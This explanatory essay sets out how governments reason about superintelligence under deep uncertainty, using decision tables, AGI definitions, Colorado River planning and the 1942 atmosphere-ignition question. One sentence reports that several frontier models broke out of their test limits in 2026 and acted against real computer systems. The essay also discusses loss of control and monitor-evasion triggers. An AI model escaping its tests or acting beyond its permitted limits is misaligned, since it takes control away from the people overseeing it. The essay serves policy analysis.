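# How governments reason about superintelligence and other technologies whose effects they cannot predict

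## What governments must decide and why the uncertainty is deep

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought. Since the early 2020s it has centered on general-purpose AI, which can write, program, analyze images and do many other tasks. The main focus has been frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models. Governments buy, regulate and compete over them without a trustworthy forecast of what the next few generations will be able to do.

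Four decisions come up often. One is whether to use AI in government itself. An agency might have a model check benefit claims, or a military might have one sift intelligence and propose targets. Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, in government or with the public. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its makers intend. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes that line in its survey of 111 American national security practitioners, most of whom serve or have served in government.

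Governments must also decide whether to let a company release a model, though so far companies have mostly decided this themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the science that experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations helped to guide. It reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most such precautions remain voluntary. A government that wants more must choose whether to require tests, attach conditions or block the release. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them, and the government cannot recall the copies.

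Governments also face decisions about trade. Training and running a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make, so a government with influence over those companies can decide which countries get the chips, the machines that produce them, or access to finished models.

The largest decision is whether to slow AI development. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the US government for a way to do so if it became necessary (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. When reporters asked President Trump about slowing down hours later, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics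 were raising "things that won't happen" (Business Day 2026, *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks*). Proposals range from a crash program like the Manhattan Project to military strikes that would stop anyone from building the most advanced systems, according to the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025). Talks are a milder option, and the American and Chinese leaders, who discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, told their representatives to set up a channel for more (CNAS 2026).

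These choices share a difficulty that Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. A car insurer cannot tell which of its drivers will crash this year, but it knows from past policies roughly how many will. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker does not know the probabilities. Someone opening the first restaurant in a quiet suburb knows it may thrive, scrape by or close, but has no past record for estimating how likely each outcome is.

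Decision makers face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or their value. A couple deciding whether to emigrate with small children can face the same problem. They cannot list all the ways their lives might turn out, and they disagree about how likely either of them is to find work. Twenty years later, they might still disagree about whether the move was a good one.

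An ordinary calculation of costs and benefits needs outcomes, probabilities and values. For advanced AI, officials have no agreement on any of them.

### Disagreement about the outcomes: what the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive work, though definitions vary widely. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses humans in all domains. Since September 2026 the US executive branch has also used "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, however capable. Transformative AI means AI that changes society as much as the largest past technological shifts did, whether or not it resembles a human mind. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) collects four definitions of the term. The earliest, from Holden Karnofsky in 2016, requires a transition comparable to the agricultural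 or industrial revolution. The paper's own core criterion is practically irreversible change, which no group could undo however motivated and well supplied. Nuclear weapons changed war in this way but had few other uses, and an AI system could plausibly do the same to one field while remaining poor at most of what people do.

AGI is the term that causes the most trouble. The same system can count as AGI under one definition and fail under another, and the companies that write the definitions have commercial reasons to prefer their own, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, said of AGI at the launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra model that "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's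 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how quickly AI systems learn unfamiliar puzzles, had just recorded a score of 99.9 percent for Astra, or 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software around the model. It declined to call the model AGI, saying that closed puzzles do not capture the open-endedness of the real world, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported.

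*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score to settle the matter. It defines AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it measures those skills with adapted versions of the tests psychologists use on people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. The score does not measure whether anyone uses the system, or for what.

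That omission matters for policy. Suppose one official takes AGI to mean that machines *can* do every task better than people, and another takes it to mean that machines *have* taken over human work. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered questions close to each definition. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, a gap of 69 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND that language models drafted and human researchers checked, attributes the gap to the extra time that economic deployment takes. It also lists the gap among the effects of question wording, so some of the 69 years may come from the wording and not from what the respondents believe about the world.

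The main danger depends on which definition officials use to date AGI's arrival. On the "can" definition, AGI exists once a single system has the ability, probably inside the company that built it. Someone could steal that system, or its makers could lose control of it, before anyone outside had used it. On the "have" definition, the obvious danger is mass unemployment, which would probably take longer to arrive. American manufacturing as a whole saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. An official who uses the "can" definition therefore has reason to secure laboratories and test models now, while one who uses the "have" definition can watch employment figures and adjust. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments do both, basing safety measures on what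 systems can do and labor policy on observed economic effects.

They add that dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or biology, may come before AGI, however it is defined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore tie their safety rules to specific dangerous capabilities. Some officials would go further and drop the terms AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence). One practitioner told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy."

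Loss of control also has competing definitions. Broadly, it is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their wording because it excludes lesser failures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a much wider definition that covers risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In July and August 2026, several frontier models broke out of the limits of their tests and acted against real computer systems. Those incidents look like at least the beginnings of a loss of control under the European definition,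 but they do not meet the narrower one unless regaining control proved extremely costly.

### Disagreement about the probabilities: where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest models now work as agents, planning and carrying out long computer tasks with little supervision, and in parts of mathematics they outdo nearly all specialists. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that leading mathematicians wrote to be too hard for AI; GPT-5, a year older, had solved about a quarter of the whole benchmark. The same month a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, and Astra put the proof into a form that a computer can check. Ability remains uneven, and Astra completed only 41.4 percent of a test of multistep office work. Forecasts of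 what comes next vary widely. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, judged four scenarios for 2030 plausible: progress stalls, slows, continues, or accelerates until AI matches people at cognitive work of every kind. Progress in 2026 has already ruled out the first scenario, in which gains ended after 2025, though a later stall remains possible. Early this year the community on the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI in about 2033, close to the median guess of the American practitioners, while some laboratory heads expected it within one to four years.

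Expertise does little to narrow the range of forecasts. For example, in a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of major open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30 percent. OpenAI published its model's proof of one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in 2026. Sharing information does not seem to help much either. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and danger.

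AI progress is partly predictable. Scaling laws, the regular relationship between the computing power used to train a model and its measured performance, have held while model size grew a millionfold. But Bengio and colleagues caution that these are observed patterns that may break, and that they predict technical scores, not usefulness. Estimates of how fast training methods improve are even less certain. The central estimate is a threefold gain in efficiency a year, but the studies are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Compounded over several years, that range is the difference between a model only a few giant companies can afford to train and one that many can.

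A single probability is also hard to use here because the odds depend on what governments and companies do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since careful training and a willingness to hold a model back would change that chance. He sells AI and benefits from the argument that its risks are manageable, but that doesn't affect the logic of his point. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about officials, who may hear that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening and still not know whether a given policy would make it 10 or 30 percent.

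### Disagreement about the values

Even a shared forecast would not settle what governments should do. Sarma and colleagues imagine a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical predictions but still disagree, because they weigh security against innovation differently. The same disagreement arises within governments, between the ministry responsible for growth and the one responsible for preventing attacks. More data about AI can only partly help governments decide how much danger to tolerate in return for leadership in AI.

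### Evidence about how officials reason

In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that many conflicts stem more from how leaders perceive their situation than from the situation itself. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues extend this to AI, arguing that an official who misjudges the technology may rely on it too heavily in one field and dismiss it in another. Officials' beliefs therefore matter, but researchers cannot observe them directly, and each of the six kinds of evidence they use instead has a characteristic weakness.

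In a survey, many people answer the same questions, so their answers can be compared. The main weakness is that the people who reply may not be representative. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks, and 111 completed the survey. The researchers say the sample may overrepresent people who already think AI is an important policy issue, and it includes nobody based outside the United States.

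Interviews let an official explain a judgment at length, but people adjust their answers to win the listener's respect. Sixteen of the 111 respondents were interviewed, and the team acknowledges that this may have influenced their answers, though probably not enough to change the totals.

Public statements are plentiful and easy to date, but each has an audience. When Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, voters, investors and Beijing could all hear him, so he would have had reason to say it whether or not he believed it.

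In a crisis exercise, or war game, officials play out an invented emergency while researchers watch how they reason. The designers' assumptions strongly affect the result. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had, so a script that fixes either one partly determines the advice.

Official documents show what a government was willing to commit to in writing, but many offices negotiate the wording. The Pentagon's sentence about imperfect alignment therefore records an agreed position and may not match the reasoning of anyone who worked on it.

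Decisions are the hardest evidence of belief to fake, because they require giving something up. But opposite beliefs can lead to the same decision. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei backs limits on selling advanced chips to China because he wants a slowdown that does not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. An official who thinks any slowdown is foolish and just wants to win the race would sign the same export rule. To learn which belief is behind a decision, a researcher has to find a case where the two would lead to different choices.

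## Methods for deciding without agreed probabilities

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the consequences are uncertain. Its basic tool is a table that lists the options and the possible states of the world, and gives each option a payoff in each state, which is a number for how good or bad the result would be. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the standard rules for choosing from such a table. They add that, under the theory, none of the main rules counts as more intelligent than the others.

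A hypothetical government has three possible AI policies. It can race, using new systems as fast as it can get them, deploy in stages, widening use only after each step has gone well, or hold back. It also faces three possible worlds. In the first, advanced AI obeys its owner and gives that owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower every rival. In the second, AI is an ordinary tool, useful to everyone who has it. In the third, nobody can control advanced AI.

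| | Obedient and decisive | Ordinary tool | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 20 | −200 |
| Deploy in stages | 60 | 18 | −40 |
| Hold back | −30 | 0 | −10 |

The numbers are illustrative, and other numbers would give other answers. Holding back scores −30 in the obedient world because a rival gets the decisive AI, and −10 in the uncontrollable world because somebody else's system still does some harm. Deploying in stages scores better than racing in the uncontrollable world because officials catch some of the trouble early.

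### A conception as a bet on one column

A conception is an official's working picture of what a technology is, which shapes how the official expects it to behave. Three conceptions of advanced AI match the three columns. The wish-granter conception is that superintelligence delivers whatever its owner asks for, so the priority is to own it first. The tool conception is that AI is an instrument that people pick up, direct and put down. The actor conception is that advanced AI may pursue aims its makers did not choose.

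An official who is sure of one conception reads only one column. One who is certain that AI will be a wish-granter chooses to race, since 100 beats 60. One who is certain that it will be a tool also races, but by a narrow margin of 20 to 18. One who is certain that it will be an uncontrollable actor holds back. Deploying in stages is not the best option in any column, so it appeals only to officials who take at least two columns seriously.

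The table also shows how to tell the two racing officials apart. Suppose an ally offers a trade deal worth 5 points to any government that deploys in stages. The tool official accepts, because staged deployment now scores 23 and racing scores 20, while the wish-granter official declines, because racing still scores 100 and staged deployment scores 65.

Dominitz and Manski call a strong belief without a credible foundation "incredible certitude", and competing beliefs of this kind "dueling certitudes". Officials can do as much damage by leaving a column out of the table as by entering a wrong number. Without the "uncontrollable" column, racing beats both alternatives in every remaining state. The opposite mistake is to treat every imaginable state as realistic and so ignore credible information about which ones are.

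### Expected value

To calculate an option's expected value, an analyst needs the table and a probability for every state. The analyst multiplies the option's payoff in each state by the probability of that state, then adds the results. The official picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose everyone agrees that AI has a 0.5 probability of being an ordinary tool. Let p be the probability that it is uncontrollable, which leaves 0.5 − p for the obedient world. The totals are then:

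- Race: 60 − 300p
- Deploy in stages: 39 − 100p
- Hold back: −15 + 20p

Racing scores highest when the probability p is below 10.5 percent, staged deployment scores highest from 10.5 to 45 percent, and holding back scores highest above 45 percent. At 5 percent, racing scores 45 and staged deployment scores 34. At 20 percent, racing scores 0 and staged deployment scores 19.

Officials who use the method this way need to agree only on which side of a threshold the probability lies, which is easier than agreeing on a forecast. The physicist Arthur Compton later described using such a cutoff before the first atomic test. Two officials who put the probability at 15 and 40 percent disagree a great deal about AI but would both deploy in stages. Officials who nearly agree can still choose differently if the threshold falls between their estimates, as it does for two who say 8 and 13 percent.

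The thresholds depend on the other probabilities. If the probability of the ordinary tool rises from 0.5 to 0.8, racing is best only when p is below 4.8 percent. Greater confidence that AI is an ordinary tool makes racing harder to justify in this example, because it lowers the chance of the large payoff that made the danger worth accepting.

Officials cannot rely on expected value when they have no sound basis for the probabilities. An analyst can ask people for personal estimates, but Dominitz and Manski count a subjective probability with little evidence behind it as another form of incredible certitude. The simple calculation also assumes that the choice of policy does not change the odds, an assumption Amodei rejects. If p, the probability of the danger, is 8 percent under both policies, racing scores 36 and a staged approach scores 31. If the caution of the staged approach lowers its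 p to 2 percent and changes nothing else, it scores 37, more than racing.

### Maximin

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950, needs no probabilities. The official picks the option whose worst payoff is the least bad. The worst payoffs are −200 for racing, −40 for stages and −30 for holding back, so the official holds back.

Maximin's weakness is that it ignores everything except each option's worst outcome. Compared with deploying in stages, holding back loses 90 points in the obedient world and 18 in the tool world, and gains 30 in the uncontrollable one. Maximin still favors holding back because its worst outcome is 10 points better. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the economy and the climate, judges that maximin decisions are often too conservative for this reason.

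Maximin can favor more use of AI when an official's worst fear is falling behind, although people tend to associate the rule with fear of runaway AI. In this table, the worst case for holding back is a rival who owns an obedient AI, with a score of −30. An official who thought this a little worse, and scored it −50, would deploy in stages under the same rule.

### Minimax regret

In 1951 Leonard Savage, another statistician, criticized maximin as too pessimistic and proposed comparing each result with the best the official could have had. An option's regret in a given state is the best payoff available in that state minus the option's own payoff. The official finds each option's largest regret and picks the option for which it is smallest.

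| Regret | Obedient and decisive | Ordinary tool | Uncontrollable | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| Deploy in stages | 40 | 2 | 30 | 40 |
| Hold back | 130 | 20 | 0 | 130 |

The official deploys in stages. Dominitz and Manski find the rule attractive because the largest regret measures how far from the best choice an official could end up.

However, the result can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose an adviser adds a crash program that skips safety testing, with payoffs of 260, 0 and −400. Its largest regret is 390, the worst of the four options. But it raises the best payoff in the obedient world from 100 to 260, which raises the largest regret of deploying in stages to 200. The largest regret of racing stays at 190, so racing becomes the choice. Anyone who controls the list of options can therefore influence the result. *Shaping the Next One Hundred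 Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) summarizes other problems that Savage described. The rule can be too sensitive to very unlikely disasters, and members of a group can manipulate the outcome by lying about how seriously they take each future.

Analysts can also combine minimax regret with expected value. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 versions of a climate-economy model from the published literature. It averages over the uncertain numbers inside each version, then uses minimax regret to choose a policy across the versions, because experts had no strong consensus on which one was right. Allowing for the disagreement between versions led to faster emissions cuts.

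### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, compares options across hundreds to millions of computed futures, because a table of three possible futures leaves out most of what could happen. Analysts look for an option that does reasonably well almost whatever happens, rather than asking which option is best.

Analysts first set out the policies a government could adopt, the uncertainties outside its control, the measures by which different groups would judge success, and the relationships that connect these, usually as a computer model. They use the model to test each policy in every future and calculate its regret under each group's measure, then look for a policy whose regret stays small across most futures and most measures. Next they search by computer for futures in which that policy does badly, change the policy to cope with them,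 and run the analysis again. The result is a policy and a description of the futures in which it would still fail, and officials must decide whether to accept that risk.

The AI table allows a small version of the search. Deploying in stages scores −40 in the uncontrollable world, assuming early stages reveal the problem in time. If that score is varied, deploying in stages has the smallest maximum regret as long as the score stays above −140. Below that, holding back does. Racing scores −200 in the same world, so staged deployment has to avoid at least 30 percent of that loss to remain the choice. Officials who could not agree on the probability of uncontrollable AI can now argue about whether early stages would give enough warning, and tests and past incidents can provide some evidence on that.

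Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, with RAND experts standing in for the interested parties. No fixed policy held up, but an adaptive one did. It set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted its measures every year to reach them within a limit on costs, and it performed well under four different ways of valuing the results. The team then asked a group to imagine surprises, added those to the model and tested the policy again. They presented the exercise as a demonstration and made no policy recommendation.

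When the method is applied to AI, its weak point is the model. Hydrologists know roughly how a reservoir responds to a dry year, but nobody has a comparable model of how a policy on releasing AI systems affects the chance of losing control of them. Lempert and colleagues also warn that the method is most vulnerable when the futures are not diverse enough, so they advise analysts to include doubtful ones and remove them later if they prove implausible. This makes sense, but someone still has to judge which futures are plausible, and much of the disagreement about AI is over that question.

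### Adaptive plans

Many robust policies change as events unfold. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) turned this idea into a planning method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. A planner sets out a long-term vision, commits to some short-term actions and prepares a framework to guide later ones.

One method is to ask how much change a policy can take before it stops meeting its goal. It grew out of a practical problem in the Netherlands, where new national climate scenarios came out in 2006 and officials had to update the plans they had based on the old ones. A dike, for example, might be sufficient up to one meter of sea level rise. Planners can work that out without knowing when the sea will rise by a meter, then use scenarios only to estimate how early or late it might happen.

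Planners start by setting a measurable goal. For each possible action, they find the point at which it would no longer meet the goal, and they list the actions that could follow. These sequences form a map like that of a metro, where passengers must change lines when one ends. Planners then choose a first action, along with any measures needed to keep the later ones available. Finally, they decide which signs to monitor and which values will trigger the next action. The trigger has to come early enough for that action to take effect. Planners often have to monitor something other than the goal itself, because the extreme events they want to prevent are too rare to show a trend.

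In the AI example, the government could deploy in stages and agree in advance to stop if a system evades its monitors. If this rule alone raises the payoff in the uncontrollable world from −40 to −20, the largest regret of deploying in stages remains 40, because it comes from the gains missed in the obedient world. If the government also agrees to speed up once systems have passed certain tests, and this raises the payoff in the obedient world from 60 to 75, the largest regret falls to 25.

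Adaptive plans work best when governments can act faster than conditions change. They can do so for sea level, but it is doubtful that they can for AI. Given how far the best models advanced in the past year, a trigger that merely starts work on a new law would probably come too late. Some actions, such as allowing a company to publish a model's weights, also rule out later options. And a trigger only helps if officials act on it when doing so is costly, which may be why Lempert and colleagues' milestone policy included a limit on costs from the start.

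### Value judgments in the payoffs

One objection is that the arithmetic makes political choices look technical. Someone decided that losing control of AI is −200 and losing the race is −30, that both belong on the same scale, and whose losses count. A citizen of a country without advanced AI might give the "obedient and decisive" column a negative number however well the owner does. The choice of rule is also a judgment, since maximin suits people who care most about the worst case. Decision theory does not settle these choices. Dominitz and Manski describe the choice of what to maximize as a "metachoice" that comes before the decision and expresses personal preferences.

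The reply is that officials make these judgments anyway, and a table lets critics challenge them by changing a number and seeing whether the choice changes. In the example, deploying in stages remains the minimax regret choice until someone multiplies every payoff in the uncontrollable column by more than 4.3, or every payoff in the obedient column by more than 4.75. Two officials can therefore disagree about how much weight each world deserves and still agree on what to do, as long as their weights stay within that range. Robust decision making applies the same test on a larger scale by evaluating each policy with several groups' measures.

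The test answers the objection for people who disagree about how much different outcomes matter, but not for people who reject the trade itself, for instance because they think no government may gamble with other countries' safety. Their view has to be represented as a constraint on the list of options, because no payoff can express it.

### Where governments have used these methods

A well-documented case is the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people. The rules for its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026, and nobody knows how dry the basin will become. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains why the agency, which runs the dams, stopped relying on risk percentages. A statement such as "a 10 percent chance of a dangerously low lake" depends heavily on the river flows analysts assume. Officials who rely on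 it overlook real dangers if the river turns out drier than assumed and impose needless cuts if it turns out wetter.

The agency tested each proposed set of rules in 1,200 possible futures, which combined 400 sequences of river flow up to the year 2060 with three starting levels for the reservoirs. It scored the proposals by the share of futures in which they met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. It then used a machine learning algorithm to find the conditions under which each proposal failed. One proposal, Supply Driven, is likely to let the lake fall below 3,500 feet if the river averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a decade. The river averaged 11.8 million from 2012 to 2021, the worst decade on record. Officials can therefore see that the proposal would probably fail if the recent drought came back, without agreeing on how likely that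 is.

The goals contain value judgments, and defining them took the agency three to six meetings with specialists for each resource, from fish to electricity. Some water managers and experts thought that the proposed cuts were too small under some scenarios and that the flow estimates did not allow for future scarcity, according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026).

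The method did not produce agreement. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026) records that after four years of talks, consensus on long-term rules "did not materialize". The federal government adopted a ten-year framework, under which it expects to issue new operating rules every two years. This is an adaptive plan of sorts, but the government chose it because the states could not agree on anything longer. The agency's final environmental study, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), adds that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts may not stabilize the reservoirs.

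Flood planners have gone further with adaptive plans. The Dutch government's Delta Programme helped develop the pathways method and adopted it, and local government in New Zealand has used it for flood risk. Planners for the Thames Estuary in Britain developed similar ideas. In climate policy, much of the formal work on regret comes from academic studies.

Scenario planning is an older and looser technique. A group writes a few contrasting stories about the future, usually without probabilities, and asks how its plans would fare in each. The Mont Fleur scenarios gave South Africans a shared vocabulary for debating the end of apartheid. The US Army has used a related method called Assumption-Based Planning, in which planners look for assumptions that would make a plan fail if they proved false, and choose signs that would warn them of this. Lempert and colleagues see two main limits in scenario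 planning. People prefer stories about one dramatic event to stories of slow change, and the method offers no systematic way to compare policies.

### AI decisions

Official scenarios for AI, such as the OECD's four for 2030, supply the columns of a decision table. An official still needs the options and their payoffs before any of the decision rules can produce a choice.

Think tanks have come closer to applying these methods to AGI. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. It lists both decline through slow adoption of AI and the gradual displacement of human decision makers through excessive adoption among the dangers, so it identifies potential regret on both sides. At RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk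 and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many long-term options open as it can. This is robust reasoning, but expressed in words rather than as a formal model. Root (2026), also at RAND, does write down strategies and payoffs in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, but as games between the players in the race to AGI. The outcome of a game depends on the choices of a rival who, unlike a river, can react to a policy.

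No published government decision on AI appears to rest on maximin, minimax regret, robust decision making or a formal adaptive plan. According to the 2026 forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, there are many probabilistic forecasts about AI but apparently no work that runs policies through large numbers of computed futures. This is one person's impression, and defense ministries may have done such work in secret. Even so, the lack of a suitable model for computing those futures would be a serious obstacle for anyone who tried.

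Governments instead publish the conclusion of a comparison without its numbers. The Pentagon, for example, has stated that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. With the payoffs in the table and a 0.5 probability that AI is an ordinary tool, a claim like this supports racing only if the chance of uncontrollable AI is below 10.5 percent. The Pentagon may think the chance is lower than that. It may also think that imperfect alignment would do far less harm than −200 suggests, or that losing to China would be much worse than −30. The statement is compatible with all three beliefs, and each would need different evidence to test it.

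## Reasoning from earlier technologies

An official who cannot assign probabilities to a new technology's effects can still compare it to an earlier one, such as the atomic bomb. The bomb did what its owner wanted, the first country to have it gained an advantage over every rival, and a large government program built it in about three years. An official who accepts the comparison has picked a column of the decision table, filled in rough payoffs and chosen to race.

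### How analogies work

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues that leaders use historical analogies to work out what to do, as well as to justify it afterwards. An analogy helps them define the situation, assess the stakes and find a remedy. It then helps them judge how likely the remedy is to succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

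Khong's main case is the American decision to send large numbers of troops to Vietnam in 1965. Many officials compared Vietnam to Korea, where the United States had stopped a communist invasion after 1950. The comparison made the stakes look high and victory look likely. It also made officials wary of China, which had entered the Korean War when American troops pushed north toward its border. That wariness helps explain why President Johnson turned down the heavier attacks on North Vietnam that some of his generals wanted. A general wish to stop communism does not explain that choice. George Ball, the under secretary of state, compared Vietnam to the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 and argued unsuccessfully against sending troops.

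A skeptic would reply that officials choose a policy first and look for a precedent later. Khong answers that officials used the same analogies in private meetings as in public speeches. This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because officials also have to persuade their colleagues in private meetings.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis explains why leaders often choose their analogies badly. They rely on events they lived through, especially early in adult life, and on events that mattered a great deal to their own country. They notice what happened more than why it happened. After a success, they tend to repeat the policy without asking how much of the success was luck. Once they have adopted an analogy, they read new information as confirming it. Officials who use the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic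 bomb, as an analogy are prone to all these mistakes except relying on personal experience, since few of them could have lived through it.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May criticized officials' haphazard use of history and advised them to list the differences between two cases as well as the similarities before drawing any lesson. According to The Strategy Bridge's *A Strategist's Cast of Characters*, Khong recommends looking at several past cases and preferring those with ambiguous lessons, because these force officials to look for answers elsewhere too.

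### Igniting the atmosphere, 1942

In the summer of 1942 a group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. At very high temperatures light atomic nuclei fuse and release energy, as they do in the Sun. If the bomb made nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, the heat released might make more fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

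J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) puts it in 1942, as Hans Bethe, another physicist at the Berkeley meeting, remembered. In a 1991 interview, printed in full in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that he had meanwhile done a rough calculation and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely". He said Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him, but Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying.

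Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the detailed argument in a classified report of August 1946. Fusion can sustain itself and spread through air only if it produces energy faster than radiation carries it away. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, millions of times more than a molecule gives off in an ordinary fire. But the hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and the X-rays escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. The comparison with the Sun fails because, as Wiescher and Langanke explain, the inside of a star is not transparent, so energy can take millions of years to get out.

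Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three authors made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They treated almost every sufficiently energetic collision as a fusion and assumed that each fusion released the full 17.7 million electronvolts. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, to a low of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to a few million degrees. They estimated that heating enough air to 100 billion degrees would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters. The bomb in the first test, code-named Trinity, contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

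They called it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but still conceded a "distant probability" that air might burn in some more complicated way. They asked for more work because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support. Bethe later wrote that ignition "is simply impossible". Wiescher and Langanke side with the more cautious view of what physicists could know in 1945, because no one had yet measured the relevant reactions. Measurements at an accelerator in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed.

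It is less clear how much of this the physicists had worked out before the test on July 16, 1945. Bethe remembered that Konopinski had settled the matter by then, and *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, gives the same account. The report itself came in August 1946. On the night of the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided that the joke had calmed people down. Delaying the test would have been awkward, because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the United States had a working bomb.

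#### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in this story is poorly documented. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton wrote that he and Oppenheimer had agreed that nobody should make the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea, but he gave no figure. The figure comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. In Buck's paraphrase, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth were more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculation came out slightly lower. The radiation physicist H. C. Dudley brought the number back to public attention in 1975. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which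 is nine times smaller.

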